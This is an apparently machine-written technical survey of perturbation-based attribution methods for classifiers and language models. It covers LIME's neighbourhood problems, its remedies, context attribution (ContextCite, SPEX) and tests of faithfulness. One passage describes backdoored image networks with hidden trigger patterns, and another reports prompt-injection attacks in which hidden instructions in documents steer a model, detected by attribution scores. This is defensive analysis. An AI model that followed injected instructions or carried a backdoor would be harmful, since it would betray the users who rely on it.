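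The replacement value also shapes the neighbourhood. Tan and colleagues explained the same images with six replacement values: black, white, red, blue, yellow and the average colour of each superpixel. The overlap between the lists of top superpixels stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 samples, although some of that disagreement may be sampling noise.

### Vanishing scores and artefacts in tables

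Even for a linear model, the easiest case for LIME, the choice of neighbourhood can give a score of zero to a feature the model uses. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that each feature's score is proportional to its weight in the model, but the constant of proportionality differs between features. In one test, the model was f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, and the data had eight other features that the model ignored. At a bandwidth of 1, the scores were about 11.4 for x₁, −4.1 for x₂ and zero for the rest. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the score of x₂ was also zero, although its weight in the model is as large as that of x₁.

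Their simplified version weights each sample by the distance between its actual values and the input's. The weighted samples then centre on a point between the average of the data and the input, and the bandwidth determines where that point lies. If it falls in the middle of the input's bin, the weighted average of the column is the same inside the bin as outside it, and a linear model shows no difference between the two. For example, suppose a column follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the input's value is 0.5, in the bin from 0 to 0.67. The score vanishes when

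ν² = (0.5 − 0.337) / (0.337 − 0) = 0.48

which is a bandwidth of about 0.69.

The actual LIME package weights samples by their masks, and Garreau and von Luxburg show in their later paper that a linear model's scores then do not depend on the bandwidth. A column's score is its weight in the model multiplied by the difference between the average value in the input's bin and the mean of the other bins' averages. The number of bins still affects the score and can make it zero. If the data are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input's value is 1, four bins have averages of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The input is in the third bin, so the difference is 2.5 − (−0.83) = 3.33. With five bins, the input is in the middle one, whose average is 0, and the mean of the other four averages is also 0, so the score is zero whatever the column's weight.

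Models built from decision trees produce a different artefact. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if two columns are both in their highest quarter and 0 otherwise. If the first column is in its highest quarter and the second is in its lowest, the output is 0, and small changes to either column leave it at 0. LIME with default settings still gives the first column a score of 0.22, compared with 0.34 when both columns are in their highest quarter and the output is 1.

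The score is 0.22 because LIME also draws samples in which the second column has moved to its highest quarter. In those samples, the first column's range decides the output. The score is a fair description of the model across the whole table, but it is misleading about the model's behaviour near this input. Garreau and von Luxburg expect such artefacts to be less visible in tables with many columns, because an input there rarely matches a distant region in all but one or two columns.

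### Global behaviour in a local explanation

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, argue that LIME often describes a model's overall behaviour instead of its behaviour near the input. They trained a random forest to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then drew the straight boundary that LIME's surrogate implied for each of three predictions. The forest's boundary is curved, but LIME's three lines had similar slopes, which followed the general layout of the data. One sloped upwards where the nearest part of the forest's boundary sloped downwards.

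To measure the problem, they drew new points from a small ball around each input, with a radius of 5% of the distance from the input to the farthest point in the dataset. They measured how well the surrogate reproduced the forest's classifications there using the *AUC*, the chance that the surrogate ranks a random point from one class above a random point from the other. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

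| Dataset | LIME, default | LIME, narrower kernel | Samples around the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card defaults | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Popularity of online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Giving distant samples less weight is a poor substitute for drawing samples nearby. Narrowing the kernel helped very little, even though the researchers chose the best width for each dataset, and it made the fit worse on the tennis data.

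The last column shows Laugel and colleagues' own method. It searches outwards from the input in ever larger spheres until it finds a point that the model classifies differently, then draws all its samples around that point. This ensures that the samples include both classes, which samples around the input might not. The method suits someone who wants to know what would change a decision, but it is less suitable for explaining an input far from any boundary, because the surrogate would describe the model's behaviour at a distant point.

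### What the remedies fix and what they assume

The following table shows how several remedies affect each source of variation.

| Remedy | Sampling noise | Neighbourhood | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule | reduces it to a chosen level | unchanged | enough time for the queries |
| GLIME-Binomial | reduces it for the same number of queries | unchanged | a sensible bandwidth |
| BayLIME | reduces it | makes scores less sensitive to the bandwidth | accurate prior scores |
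| ALIME | reduces it | replaces the distance measure | a learned distance that suits the model |
| DLIME | eliminates it | uses a cluster of real examples | suitable data close to the input |

**Prior scores.** BayLIME starts from a prior estimate of each score and updates it with LIME's samples. In the simplest case, with one component and equal weights w,

score = [λ · prior + αwn · LIME's score] / (λ + αwn)

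Here λ represents confidence in the prior, and α is higher when the model's outputs lie closer to the linear fit. If λ/α is 200 and w is 0.5, the prior makes up 80% of the score after 100 samples and about 4% after 10,000. Ordinary ridge regression is the special case in which every prior score is zero, so the shrinkage that Tan and colleagues found occurs when this zero prior outweighs the data.

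Zhao and colleagues explained predictions of Boston house prices 200 times each and measured how well the rankings agreed. Informative priors made BayLIME's rankings more consistent, especially with few samples, and less sensitive to the bandwidth. Without such priors, BayLIME did no better than LIME. Much of this gain is automatic, because averaging in a prior that doesn't change between runs makes the result more stable. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

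Their more informative test used networks with a *backdoor*, a hidden flaw that makes the network misclassify any image containing a certain small pattern. The correct explanation of such an error is the pattern. Their prior was the output of a tool that tries to reconstruct it. In one network, the reconstruction did not overlap with the true pattern at all, but combining it with LIME still raised the explanation's overlap with the pattern from 0.385 to 0.406. In another, the overlap rose from 0.599 to 0.637. So the prior added some information, though not much.

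ALIME measures the distance between inputs by training an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the input from them. It draws a large set of samples in advance, keeps those whose compressed versions are closest to the input's, and gives the closest ones the most weight. On three medical datasets, Shankaranarayana and Runje found that ALIME's surrogate fitted the model better than LIME's and that its scores varied less over ten runs, though they measured stability on only one randomly chosen patient per dataset. The autoencoder learns similarity from the patients' records, so it may not match which patients the black-box model treats alike.

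**Real examples.** DLIME groups the training data into clusters, picks the cluster nearest to the input and fits a linear model to the black-box model's outputs for the examples in that cluster. The procedure isn't random, so it gives the same scores every time, but a different training set could produce different clusters and scores. Shankaranarayana and Runje object that a model may have memorised its training examples, in which case its outputs for them are weak evidence of how it behaves on new inputs. Tan and colleagues add that the nearest cluster may not give a good local approximation.

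**Stopping rules.** A program can keep sampling until the scores are precise enough, instead of fixing the number of samples in advance. Zhou, Hooker and Wang use a statistical test to decide when to stop, and Slack and colleagues use the width of a Bayesian interval around each score. The number of samples needed depends on how close the scores are. If 1,000 samples are just enough to separate two scores that differ by 0.04, separating two that differ by 0.01 takes about 16,000. Tan and colleagues report that Zhou, Hooker and Wang's method substantially increases computing time.

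A stopping rule cannot detect a badly chosen neighbourhood. With enough samples, the word "came" would get a precise score at either bandwidth, negative at one and positive at the other.

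## Attributing a language model's output to parts of its prompt

LIME explains a numerical output, such as a classifier's score, but a language model produces text. Suppose someone gives a model five news articles and asks who won an election, and it answers "Maria Lopez won by two points." To find out which sentences led to that answer, one can still delete sentences and query the model again, but must first decide how to turn each result into a number.

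Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call this task *context attribution* in *ContextCite*. The context is the material that accompanies the question in the prompt.

### Turning an answer into a number

The usual choice is to keep the original answer fixed and measure how probable it remains when part of the context is missing. A language model writes one *token* at a time (a word or part of a word) and gives each possible next token a probability. The log-probability of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens:

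log p(answer | prompt) = Σ log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer)

The model does not have to write anything new for this. It processes the altered prompt and the old answer together in one pass.

Suppose the answer has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.12. Deleting one sentence lowers the probability of the winner's name from 0.9 to 0.01. The answer's probability then falls by about 0.12, to 0.0014, and its log-probability falls by 4.5. If the deletion instead lowered the name's probability to 0.0001, the answer's probability would still fall by about 0.12, but its log-probability would fall by 9.1. ContextCite uses the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which are almost the same as log p when an answer is improbable, as most long answers are.

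The score of a fixed answer depends on the answer's exact wording. If deleting part of the prompt makes the model switch to "Lopez was the winner", the original wording becomes less probable even though the meaning is the same.

Some companies' models return only text, without probabilities. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) handle this case in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* by generating a new answer for each altered prompt and measuring its similarity to the original answer. They tried several measures, including the cosine between numerical representations of the two answers, the probability that another language model would write the original answer when given the new one, and BERTScore, which compares the answers token by token. Similarity measures can give a high score to answers that contradict each other, such as "Lopez won by two points" and "Lopez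 lost by two points", because they share nearly all their words.

On news summaries by a small model, the log-probability gave clearly different rankings from the text-based measures. Explanations based on it also did well when the researchers tested them with other measures, so the researchers recommend using the log-probability where it is available. Of the text-based measures that could be used instead, BERTScore came closest to it.

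### What to delete, and how

ContextCite usually treats each sentence of the context as a component and keeps the question unchanged. In its test datasets, the average context length ranged from 32 sentences for news articles to 166 for Wikipedia articles, and the longest context had 872.

ContextCite removes a sentence by deleting it, which can change what the other sentences mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. A placeholder would at least show the model that something is missing, but it would make the prompt less like ordinary text.

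### ContextCite, step by step

To explain an answer, ContextCite goes through these steps:

1. Split the context into d sentences.
2. Draw a random mask that keeps each sentence with probability 1/2.
3. Delete the other sentences and compute the log odds of the original answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, between 32 and 256 times in the main experiments.
5. Fit a linear surrogate to the results with the Lasso, and report its coefficients as the scores.

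It explains one statement within a longer answer by computing the log odds of that statement alone while keeping the earlier part of the answer fixed. It can reuse the same queries for every statement.

| | Original LIME for text | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|
| Component | distinct word | sentence |
| Number explained | class probability | log odds of the original answer |
| Masks | random number of deletions | each sentence stays with probability 1/2 |
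| Proximity weights | yes | none |
| Surrogate | linear, at most K components | linear, with a fixed Lasso penalty |
| Final scores | refitted without the Lasso | the Lasso's own coefficients |

ContextCite uses no proximity weights, so every mask counts equally. Its scores therefore estimate Banzhaf values for the log odds, though the penalty shrinks these estimates somewhat towards zero. The scores describe how the answer depends on a sentence when about half the context is missing.

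With 98 sentences, ordinary least squares would need at least 99 queries to determine 98 scores and an intercept. In one example of that size, ContextCite needed only 32. The Lasso can use fewer queries when only a few sentences affect the answer. If k of the d sentences do, the number of queries it needs grows roughly as k · log d, so doubling the length of the context adds few queries. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether few sentences matter by deleting them one at a time, and found that usually only a handful changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more.

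The ContextCite paper compared its method with leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to sentences, and with scores based on attention weights, gradients and semantic similarity. The tests used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets and two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One measure was the fall in the answer's log-probability after deleting the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. The other used prompts that kept only a random subset of the sentences, and measured how well the sum of the kept sentences' scores predicted the ranking of these prompts by the answer's probability.

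With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat all the alternatives on both measures, and it improved further with 64, 128 and 256. Attention weights came close to it on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also found more influential sentences than KernelSHAP, especially with few queries. ContextCite's predictions were less accurate when the components were single words, perhaps because an answer depends on more words than sentences and because words depend more strongly on one another.

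When only one sentence is deleted, no method can beat leave-one-out, which by definition picks the sentence with the largest effect. The prediction test suits ContextCite because it uses the same kind of random mask that ContextCite is fitted to. How many fewer queries ContextCite needs than leave-one-out depends on the text. Leave-one-out needs 167 queries for an average Wikipedia article in the tests, but only about 33 for an average news article, which is hardly more than ContextCite's minimum.

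ContextCite fails when many sentences repeat the same fact. If ten sentences name the winner and any one of them is enough, a random mask deletes all ten with a probability of 1 in 1,024. A sample of 32 masks will almost certainly not include such a mask, so all ten sentences will score close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few masks to test the surrogate's predictions. That test would not reveal this failure, because the held-back masks would almost certainly not include one that deletes all ten sentences either.

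### From sentences to phrases

Monteiro Paes and colleagues' framework, *MExGen*, first scores whole sentences, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores these together with the remaining sentences. Suppose a document has 40 sentences of 12 phrases each, and the method makes ten queries for each unit it scores. Scoring all 480 phrases directly takes 4,800 queries. Scoring the sentences takes 400, and splitting the top three leaves 37 sentences and 36 phrases, which take another 730, for a total of 1,130.

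The framework can use several scoring methods, including a version of LIME called C-LIME, which is unrelated to the Gaussian-noise method of the same name. C-LIME sets the number of queries according to the number of components. It never removes more than a few components at once, so its scores are closer to occlusion scores than ContextCite's are. If three sentences repeat a fact and C-LIME removes at most two at a time, all three score zero, whereas ContextCite would give each about a quarter of the fact's effect.

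Another option, L-SHAP, averages a component's marginal contributions over small sets of its neighbours. This keeps the number of queries proportional to the length of the text, but it cannot detect when a sentence matters only in combination with another several pages away.

The next table compares these methods with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default for text. The researchers removed the highest-ranked parts of the input, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured the area under the curve of the change in output. Higher scores are better, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

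| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

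C-LIME was best or tied for best in four of the five rows. Its lead over leave-one-out was small for DistilBart and Flan-T5-Large, so the additional queries improved the results only slightly for those two models.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed explanations of ten summaries to 88 machine-learning practitioners. The participants thought that C-LIME explained the model better than L-SHAP, and that using BERTScore explained it better than using the log-probability. But they could see only the text and the highlighting, not how the model responded to deletions, so their answers measure how convincing the explanations looked.

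### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Every query makes the model process most of a long prompt again. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, reduce this cost for leave-one-out in several ways:

- **Reusing earlier work.** Deleting the 50th sentence doesn't change how the model processes the first 49, so a program can store those intermediate results. In theory this halves the computation. In practice it made the method about 1.6 times as fast.
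- **Deleting paragraphs first.** The program scores whole paragraphs, keeps the best ones and scores only their sentences. With ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, keeping two paragraphs cuts the computation by a factor of about 7.7.
- **Using a smaller model.** A small model from the same family measures how probable the large model's answer is. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter relative had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's own scores. With 1 billion parameters the correlation was still 0.88.
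- **Using a smaller model as a filter.** The small model picks out promising sentences and the large one rescores them. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of those with exceptionally high scores from the large model.

Combining these methods made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast, and scoring an answer then took about a thirtieth as long as generating it.

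Paragraph scores are a good guide only if a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, the correlation between the paragraph's effect and that sum was 0.97. Scores from a small model can be misleading if it needs the context for a fact that the large model learned in training.

In these tests, AttriBoT's scores agreed with leave-one-out scores as closely as ContextCite's did, with far less computation. The comparison favors AttriBoT because ContextCite doesn't estimate leave-one-out scores. It averages over contexts with about half their parts removed, so its scores would differ from leave-one-out even with unlimited queries, for the same reason that Banzhaf values differ from occlusion.

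### Facts that matter only together

Answering a question such as "Where was the director of this film born?" may require both a sentence that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. A linear surrogate has no term for the pair, so if all perturbed prompts are weighted equally, it gives the two sentences the same scores as it would if either alone were enough.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress." Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, but don't show that the two words make the sentence positive only as a pair.

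The remedy is to add terms for groups of components. The *Fourier transform* of the set function does this for every possible group T:

u(S) = Σ over groups T of F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|

The term for T adds F(T) when the mask keeps an even number of the group's members and subtracts it when the number is odd. For two sentences A and B and an output of 0 or 1, the coefficients are:

| Coefficient | Both needed | Either is enough |
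|---|---|---|
| F(∅) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| F({A}) and F({B}) | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| F({A, B}) | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The Banzhaf value of a component is −2 · F({i}), or 0.5 in both columns. The pair's coefficient has opposite signs in the two columns, so it distinguishes joint evidence from redundant evidence. Shapley values can also be computed from the coefficients without further queries.

The number of groups makes this difficult. A hundred sentences form 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. Earlier methods fitted a term for every group up to a chosen size and could handle only about 20 components. SPEX instead assumes that only a few coefficients are large and uses masks designed to find them without testing every group.

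At its highest tested setting, SPEX starts from eight random masks and combines them in every possible way to make 256 masks. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums, each over a different batch of coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient, but they don't show which group it belongs to.

To identify the group, SPEX repeats the 256 queries, switching the same selection of components between kept and removed in each one. This flips the sign of F(T) if the selection contains an odd number of T's members. Repeating this with different selections gives each group its own pattern of plus and minus signs. The selections come from an error-correcting code, so SPEX can often identify the group even when smaller coefficients corrupt some of the signs. It then subtracts that group's coefficient and looks for the next.

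For 93 to 215 components, SPEX uses 40 selections plus the unaltered version with each of three independent sets of 256 starting masks, for a total of 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 queries.

Kang and colleagues gave every method the same number of queries, then measured R² on 10,000 random masks per example. They divided film reviews into words and HotpotQA examples into sentences.

| Input | Components | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP |
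|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

LIME's R² stays at about 0.6 on the reviews despite tens of thousands of queries. More sampling would not help much, because the limit comes from LIME's linear form. SHAP's negative R² values mean that its surrogate predicts worse than a constant would. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that Shapley values sum to a fixed total.

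For reviews of 256 to 511 words, SPEX's surrogate had only about 100 non-zero coefficients on average. A surrogate with a term for every pair did about as well as SPEX where it was still feasible, scoring 0.90 on the shorter reviews and 0.59 on the shorter HotpotQA contexts. SPEX's main advantage is that it also works on long inputs. In one context of 128 sentences, its strongest group of three was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

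### Using decision trees to find the groups

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of queries about tenfold by exploiting another regularity, which is that when a group of components has a large coefficient, its smaller subgroups usually do too. For film reviews and captioned images, removing one member from a group with one of the largest coefficients left a group that also had a large coefficient more than 80% of the time.

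ProxySPEX queries the language model on random masks and fits *gradient boosted trees* to the outputs. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree that checks whether sentence 3 is present and then checks for sentence 8 can represent an interaction between the two sentences. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without further queries, and keeps the largest ones. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the fit.

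Across four datasets, the resulting surrogates were 15% to 25% more faithful than a Lasso with the same queries, and the Lasso stopped improving as the number of queries grew. Boosted trees performed poorly in simulations where a group of five components mattered but none of its subgroups did. A tree is built by adding one component at a time, and in these cases little indicates which components to add.

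The table shows how many queries each method would need for a context of 100 sentences, at the settings its developers tested.

| Method | Queries |
|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32–256 |
| Leave-one-out | 101 |
| ProxySPEX | about 1,300–5,300 |
| SPEX | 1,968–31,488 |

At one cent per query, an explanation would cost between 32 cents and $315. Two hundred coefficients for overlapping groups of sentences are also much harder to read than a ranked list, as both groups of researchers acknowledge. A reasonable compromise is to start with ContextCite and estimate interactions only if its surrogate poorly predicts the model's output on held-out masks.

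### Influence, support and reasoning

A high score means that removing the text made the answer less probable, but the text may not support the answer. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, the misread sentence should score high even though it contradicts the answer. Citations that a model writes itself, by contrast, are meant to point to text that supports a statement, whether or not the model relied on it.

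Attribution scores can help check a model's answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B judged the correctness of its own answers more accurately when it was given only the highest-scoring parts of the context than when it was given all of it. Its accuracy also rose when it answered again from only those parts, which suggests that irrelevant text caused some of its errors.

Influence is also what matters in a *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read. ContextCite gave the hidden instructions the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. It did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini and 85% of 22 computer-optimised ones. In one apparent failure, an attack was meant to stop the model from summarising an article about Tupper Lake, but ContextCite singled out a sentence about a protester who set himself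 on fire. The model refused that topic even without the attack, so the sentence probably did influence it more than the attack did.

A low score is harder to interpret, because the context may repeat the fact elsewhere or the model may know it from training. The source may also affect a statement through earlier parts of the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." With the first sentence held fixed, the age no longer depends on the document that gave the birth year.

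This problem is likely to be worse for models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning stays fixed, the final answer may hardly depend on the prompt. Generating new reasoning for every mask would capture the prompt's indirect influence, but it takes far more compute and adds random variation. The same choice arises for an agent whose later searches depend on a document it read earlier.

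Even accurate scores for groups of inputs don't show how the model uses those groups. Butler and colleagues describe their method as answering "what combinations of inputs matter?" and leave the computation inside the model to other methods. Kang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, on an altered trolley problem in which the trolley was heading away from the five people, so there was no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. They suggest that the model may have been overfitted to the original puzzle. The scores fit this explanation, but they would also fit a general tendency to favour action when a prompt mentions a lever. Rewriting the puzzle with a cart and a switch would help to distinguish the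 two explanations.

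## Testing whether the scores are faithful

Attributions usually can't be checked against correct scores, because nobody knows in advance how much each part of an input contributed to the network's output. Even complete knowledge of the model would not identify a single correct set of scores, because the methods measure different quantities. The zebra classifier's rule fits in one line, but occlusion, Banzhaf values and Shapley values give its segments different scores, each correct by its own definition.

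Asking people which parts look important doesn't help either, because that tests plausibility, and a model may rely on something people would ignore. Researchers therefore use substitute tests, each of which measures something slightly different.

### Models with known answers

One option is to build a model or test case in which the important features are known. The 2016 recall experiment did this with classifiers limited to ten features. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) applied the idea to a new kind of language model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text. LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out apply directly to such models, and running 512 masks took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds per input.

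Delaunay planted rules in 86 test cases. Under some rules either of two triggers was enough for an answer, while others required both. Where either was enough, KernelSHAP recovered the interaction between the triggers in 57.1% to 82.1% of cases when fitted to probabilities, and in 89.3% to 100% when fitted to log odds from the same queries. The second trigger still changes the log odds noticeably when the first has already pushed the probability close to 1. Where both triggers were required, the two versions did about equally well.

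Known answers can be uncertain, because a model may not follow the planted rule. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used 100 pairs of inputs that differed by one edit, and scored a network's internal features instead of words. The model's response moved in the expected direction for 77% of removals and 70% of insertions. SHAP identified the features affected by removals barely better than chance (AUC 0.520) and those affected by insertions much better (0.792). The low AUC for removals may be partly due to the model not responding to some edits as intended.

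Success on a planted rule also doesn't guarantee success on an ordinary prediction, which may depend weakly on hundreds of features.

### A deletion curve by hand

The most common tests, deletion and insertion, don't require knowing the correct explanation. Deletion removes components in order of their scores, highest first, and insertion adds them back in the same order. Both tests track the model's output along the way and measure the area under the resulting curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

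For the zebra image with a grey fill, the deletion curve depends only on when the grass goes.

| Order of removal | Original | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass last | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Grass earlier | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The area is the average height of the curve when straight lines join the points. For the upper row, that is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1)/4 = 0.6.

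The test checks only the ranking. LIME, RISE, Banzhaf values and Shapley values all rank the grass last, so they all get an area of 0.6, although their scores for a zebra segment range from 0.049 to 0.9. Occlusion gives all four segments the same score, so if a program breaks the tie at random, the grass comes last a quarter of the time and the average area is 0.75.

The same ranking can do well on insertion and badly on deletion. Suppose a method ranks one zebra segment first, the grass second and the other two zebra segments after that. Restoring the first segment brings the output back to 0.9, so the insertion area is 0.8, the best possible. The deletion area is also 0.8, which is the worst possible for that test.

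Researchers who test text models often use only one point on each curve. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in probability after removing the k highest-scoring words, and *sufficiency* is how much of the probability remains after removing all the other words. With k = 1, even the best possible ranking of the zebra image's segments has a comprehensiveness of zero, because the other two zebra segments are still there.

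### Tests that share a method's choices

Like the attribution methods, a deletion test needs a replacement value for the features it removes, and its result can depend on that value. For example, a hypothetical classifier gives a picture an output of 0.9 and relies on a plain yellow patch and a striped patch. Because the yellow patch is plain, filling it with its own average colour changes nothing, while filling the striped patch with its average colour lowers the output to 0.5. Filling with grey instead lowers the output to 0.3 for the yellow patch, 0.5 for the striped patch and 0.1 for both together.

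A method that uses average colours therefore ranks the stripes first, and a method that uses grey ranks the yellow patch first. The deletion areas, where lower is better, are:

| Ranking | Test fills with average colour | Test fills with grey |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes first | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Yellow first | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Each method wins when the test uses its own fill. Covert and colleagues measured the same effect with real scores. They built 80 methods, 68 of them new, by combining ways of removing features with ways of summarising the results. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, they explained the network's loss and ran deletion tests on 100 digits. The tests removed pixels in three ways:

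- They replaced the pixels with zeros.
- They used a stand-in network, trained to reproduce the original network's predictions when pixels are missing. This approximates averaging over conditional draws.
- They used a new classifier trained on digits with missing pixels.

Deleting important pixels should raise the loss, so higher scores are better here. Only scores in the same column are comparable.

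| Removal in the explanation | Summary | Test with zeros | Test with stand-in | Test with new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Occlusion | 4.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Zeros | Average when visible (as in RISE) | 9.51 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Zeros | Banzhaf value | 5.64 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Zeros | Shapley value | 10.29 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Stand-in | Occlusion | 1.49 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Stand-in | Average when visible | 2.91 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
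| Stand-in | Banzhaf value | 1.94 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Stand-in | Shapley value | 4.44 | 3.15 | 3.73 |

Shapley value explanations based on zeros score more than twice as high as those based on the stand-in when the test uses zeros, but less than a sixth as high when the test uses the stand-in. The new classifier doesn't exactly copy any method's procedure, but it also favours the stand-in because both approximate conditional draws. Covert and colleagues note that the test with the new classifier measures how much information the pixels carry about the digit, not faithfulness to the original network.

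Mask size also matters. A deletion curve passes through every size, from one missing pixel to all of them, and the Shapley value gives every size equal weight. Covert and colleagues use this to explain why the Shapley value did best. Banzhaf values depend mostly on masks with about half the pixels missing. The experiment did not include LIME's own weighted fit, but the Banzhaf value is close to that fit for images with many superpixels.

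A faithfulness test can measure the same quantity that a method uses as its score. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) compares methods partly by how well their scores correlate with the drop in probability when one stretch of a signal is hidden. Plain occlusion with the same fill would get a correlation of 1, because its scores are those drops. Delaunay reports that fitting KernelSHAP to log odds made it significantly more faithful when faithfulness was also measured in log odds.

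Some newer methods search directly for rankings that do well on the insertion and deletion tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that optimises the areas under both curves. The region search by Gu and colleagues maximises the output on partly masked images, which is nearly what the insertion test measures. When such a method scores best on these tests, its optimisation has worked. That is useful to someone who wants a small set of regions that keeps the output high, but it is weak evidence that the method explains the model better in general.

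Researchers can make these tests fairer, but this does not remove the problem. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on the replacement value, so a single value is not enough. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* repeats its evaluation with two kinds of perturbation. The study of power signals deletes the same amount at each step for every method, so that no method benefits from a finer resolution.

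Another check randomizes the network's weights instead of changing the input. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned. Passing this check is only weak evidence of faithfulness, since an unfaithful explanation can change too.

### Retraining without the top features

A model may behave oddly on a half-deleted input simply because its training data contained none. ROAR (Remove and Retrain), a test by Hooker and colleagues, addresses this by deleting the highest-scoring features from the training data and training a new model. A larger drop in accuracy indicates that the scores rank the features better.

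However, the retrained model can learn to use whatever features are left. Suppose a dataset contains a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the original model uses only the Celsius column. The correct attribution ranks Celsius first. When that column is deleted, the retrained model uses Fahrenheit and is just as accurate, so the correct attribution fails the test. Retraining tests whether the top-ranked features contain information that the other features can't supply, which is the right test for choosing what data to collect.

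Covert and colleagues used retraining for that purpose. They ranked 100 genes by how much they helped a model classify the breast tumours of 510 patients, then trained new models on the top gene, the top two and so on up to the top 20. Shapley values with the stand-in did best overall. Scoring each gene by its effect when added alone did poorly, possibly because it ignores interactions between genes.

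### Predicting the output for unseen masks

Users can also test LIME's surrogate on masks held out from the fit, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest for ContextCite. Han and colleagues point out that LIME implementations generally skip this step, so the surrogate can overfit a small sample.

The overfitting can be severe. If the outputs were unrelated to the masks, an ordinary regression with 50 components and 60 masks would still have an average R² of 50/59, or 0.85, on the masks used for the fit. With 1,000 masks, the average would be 0.05. On held-out masks, the R² would be zero or below in both cases.

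This check suits LIME because it tests what LIME is designed to do, but it applies only to masks like those in the sample. A low R² shows that the effects of components vary so much between masks that their averages leave out most of what the model does. The coefficients can still be correct, since a Banzhaf value is exactly the average effect of adding a component, however badly a linear model fits.

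### Why the methods disagree

Low correlations between methods, such as those Sarpong and Commey cite, could come from sampling noise, differences in what the methods measure, or both.

Running each method twice helps to separate them. If the noise in different runs is independent, then for ordinary correlations

observed correlation ≈ correlation without noise × √(r₁ · r₂)

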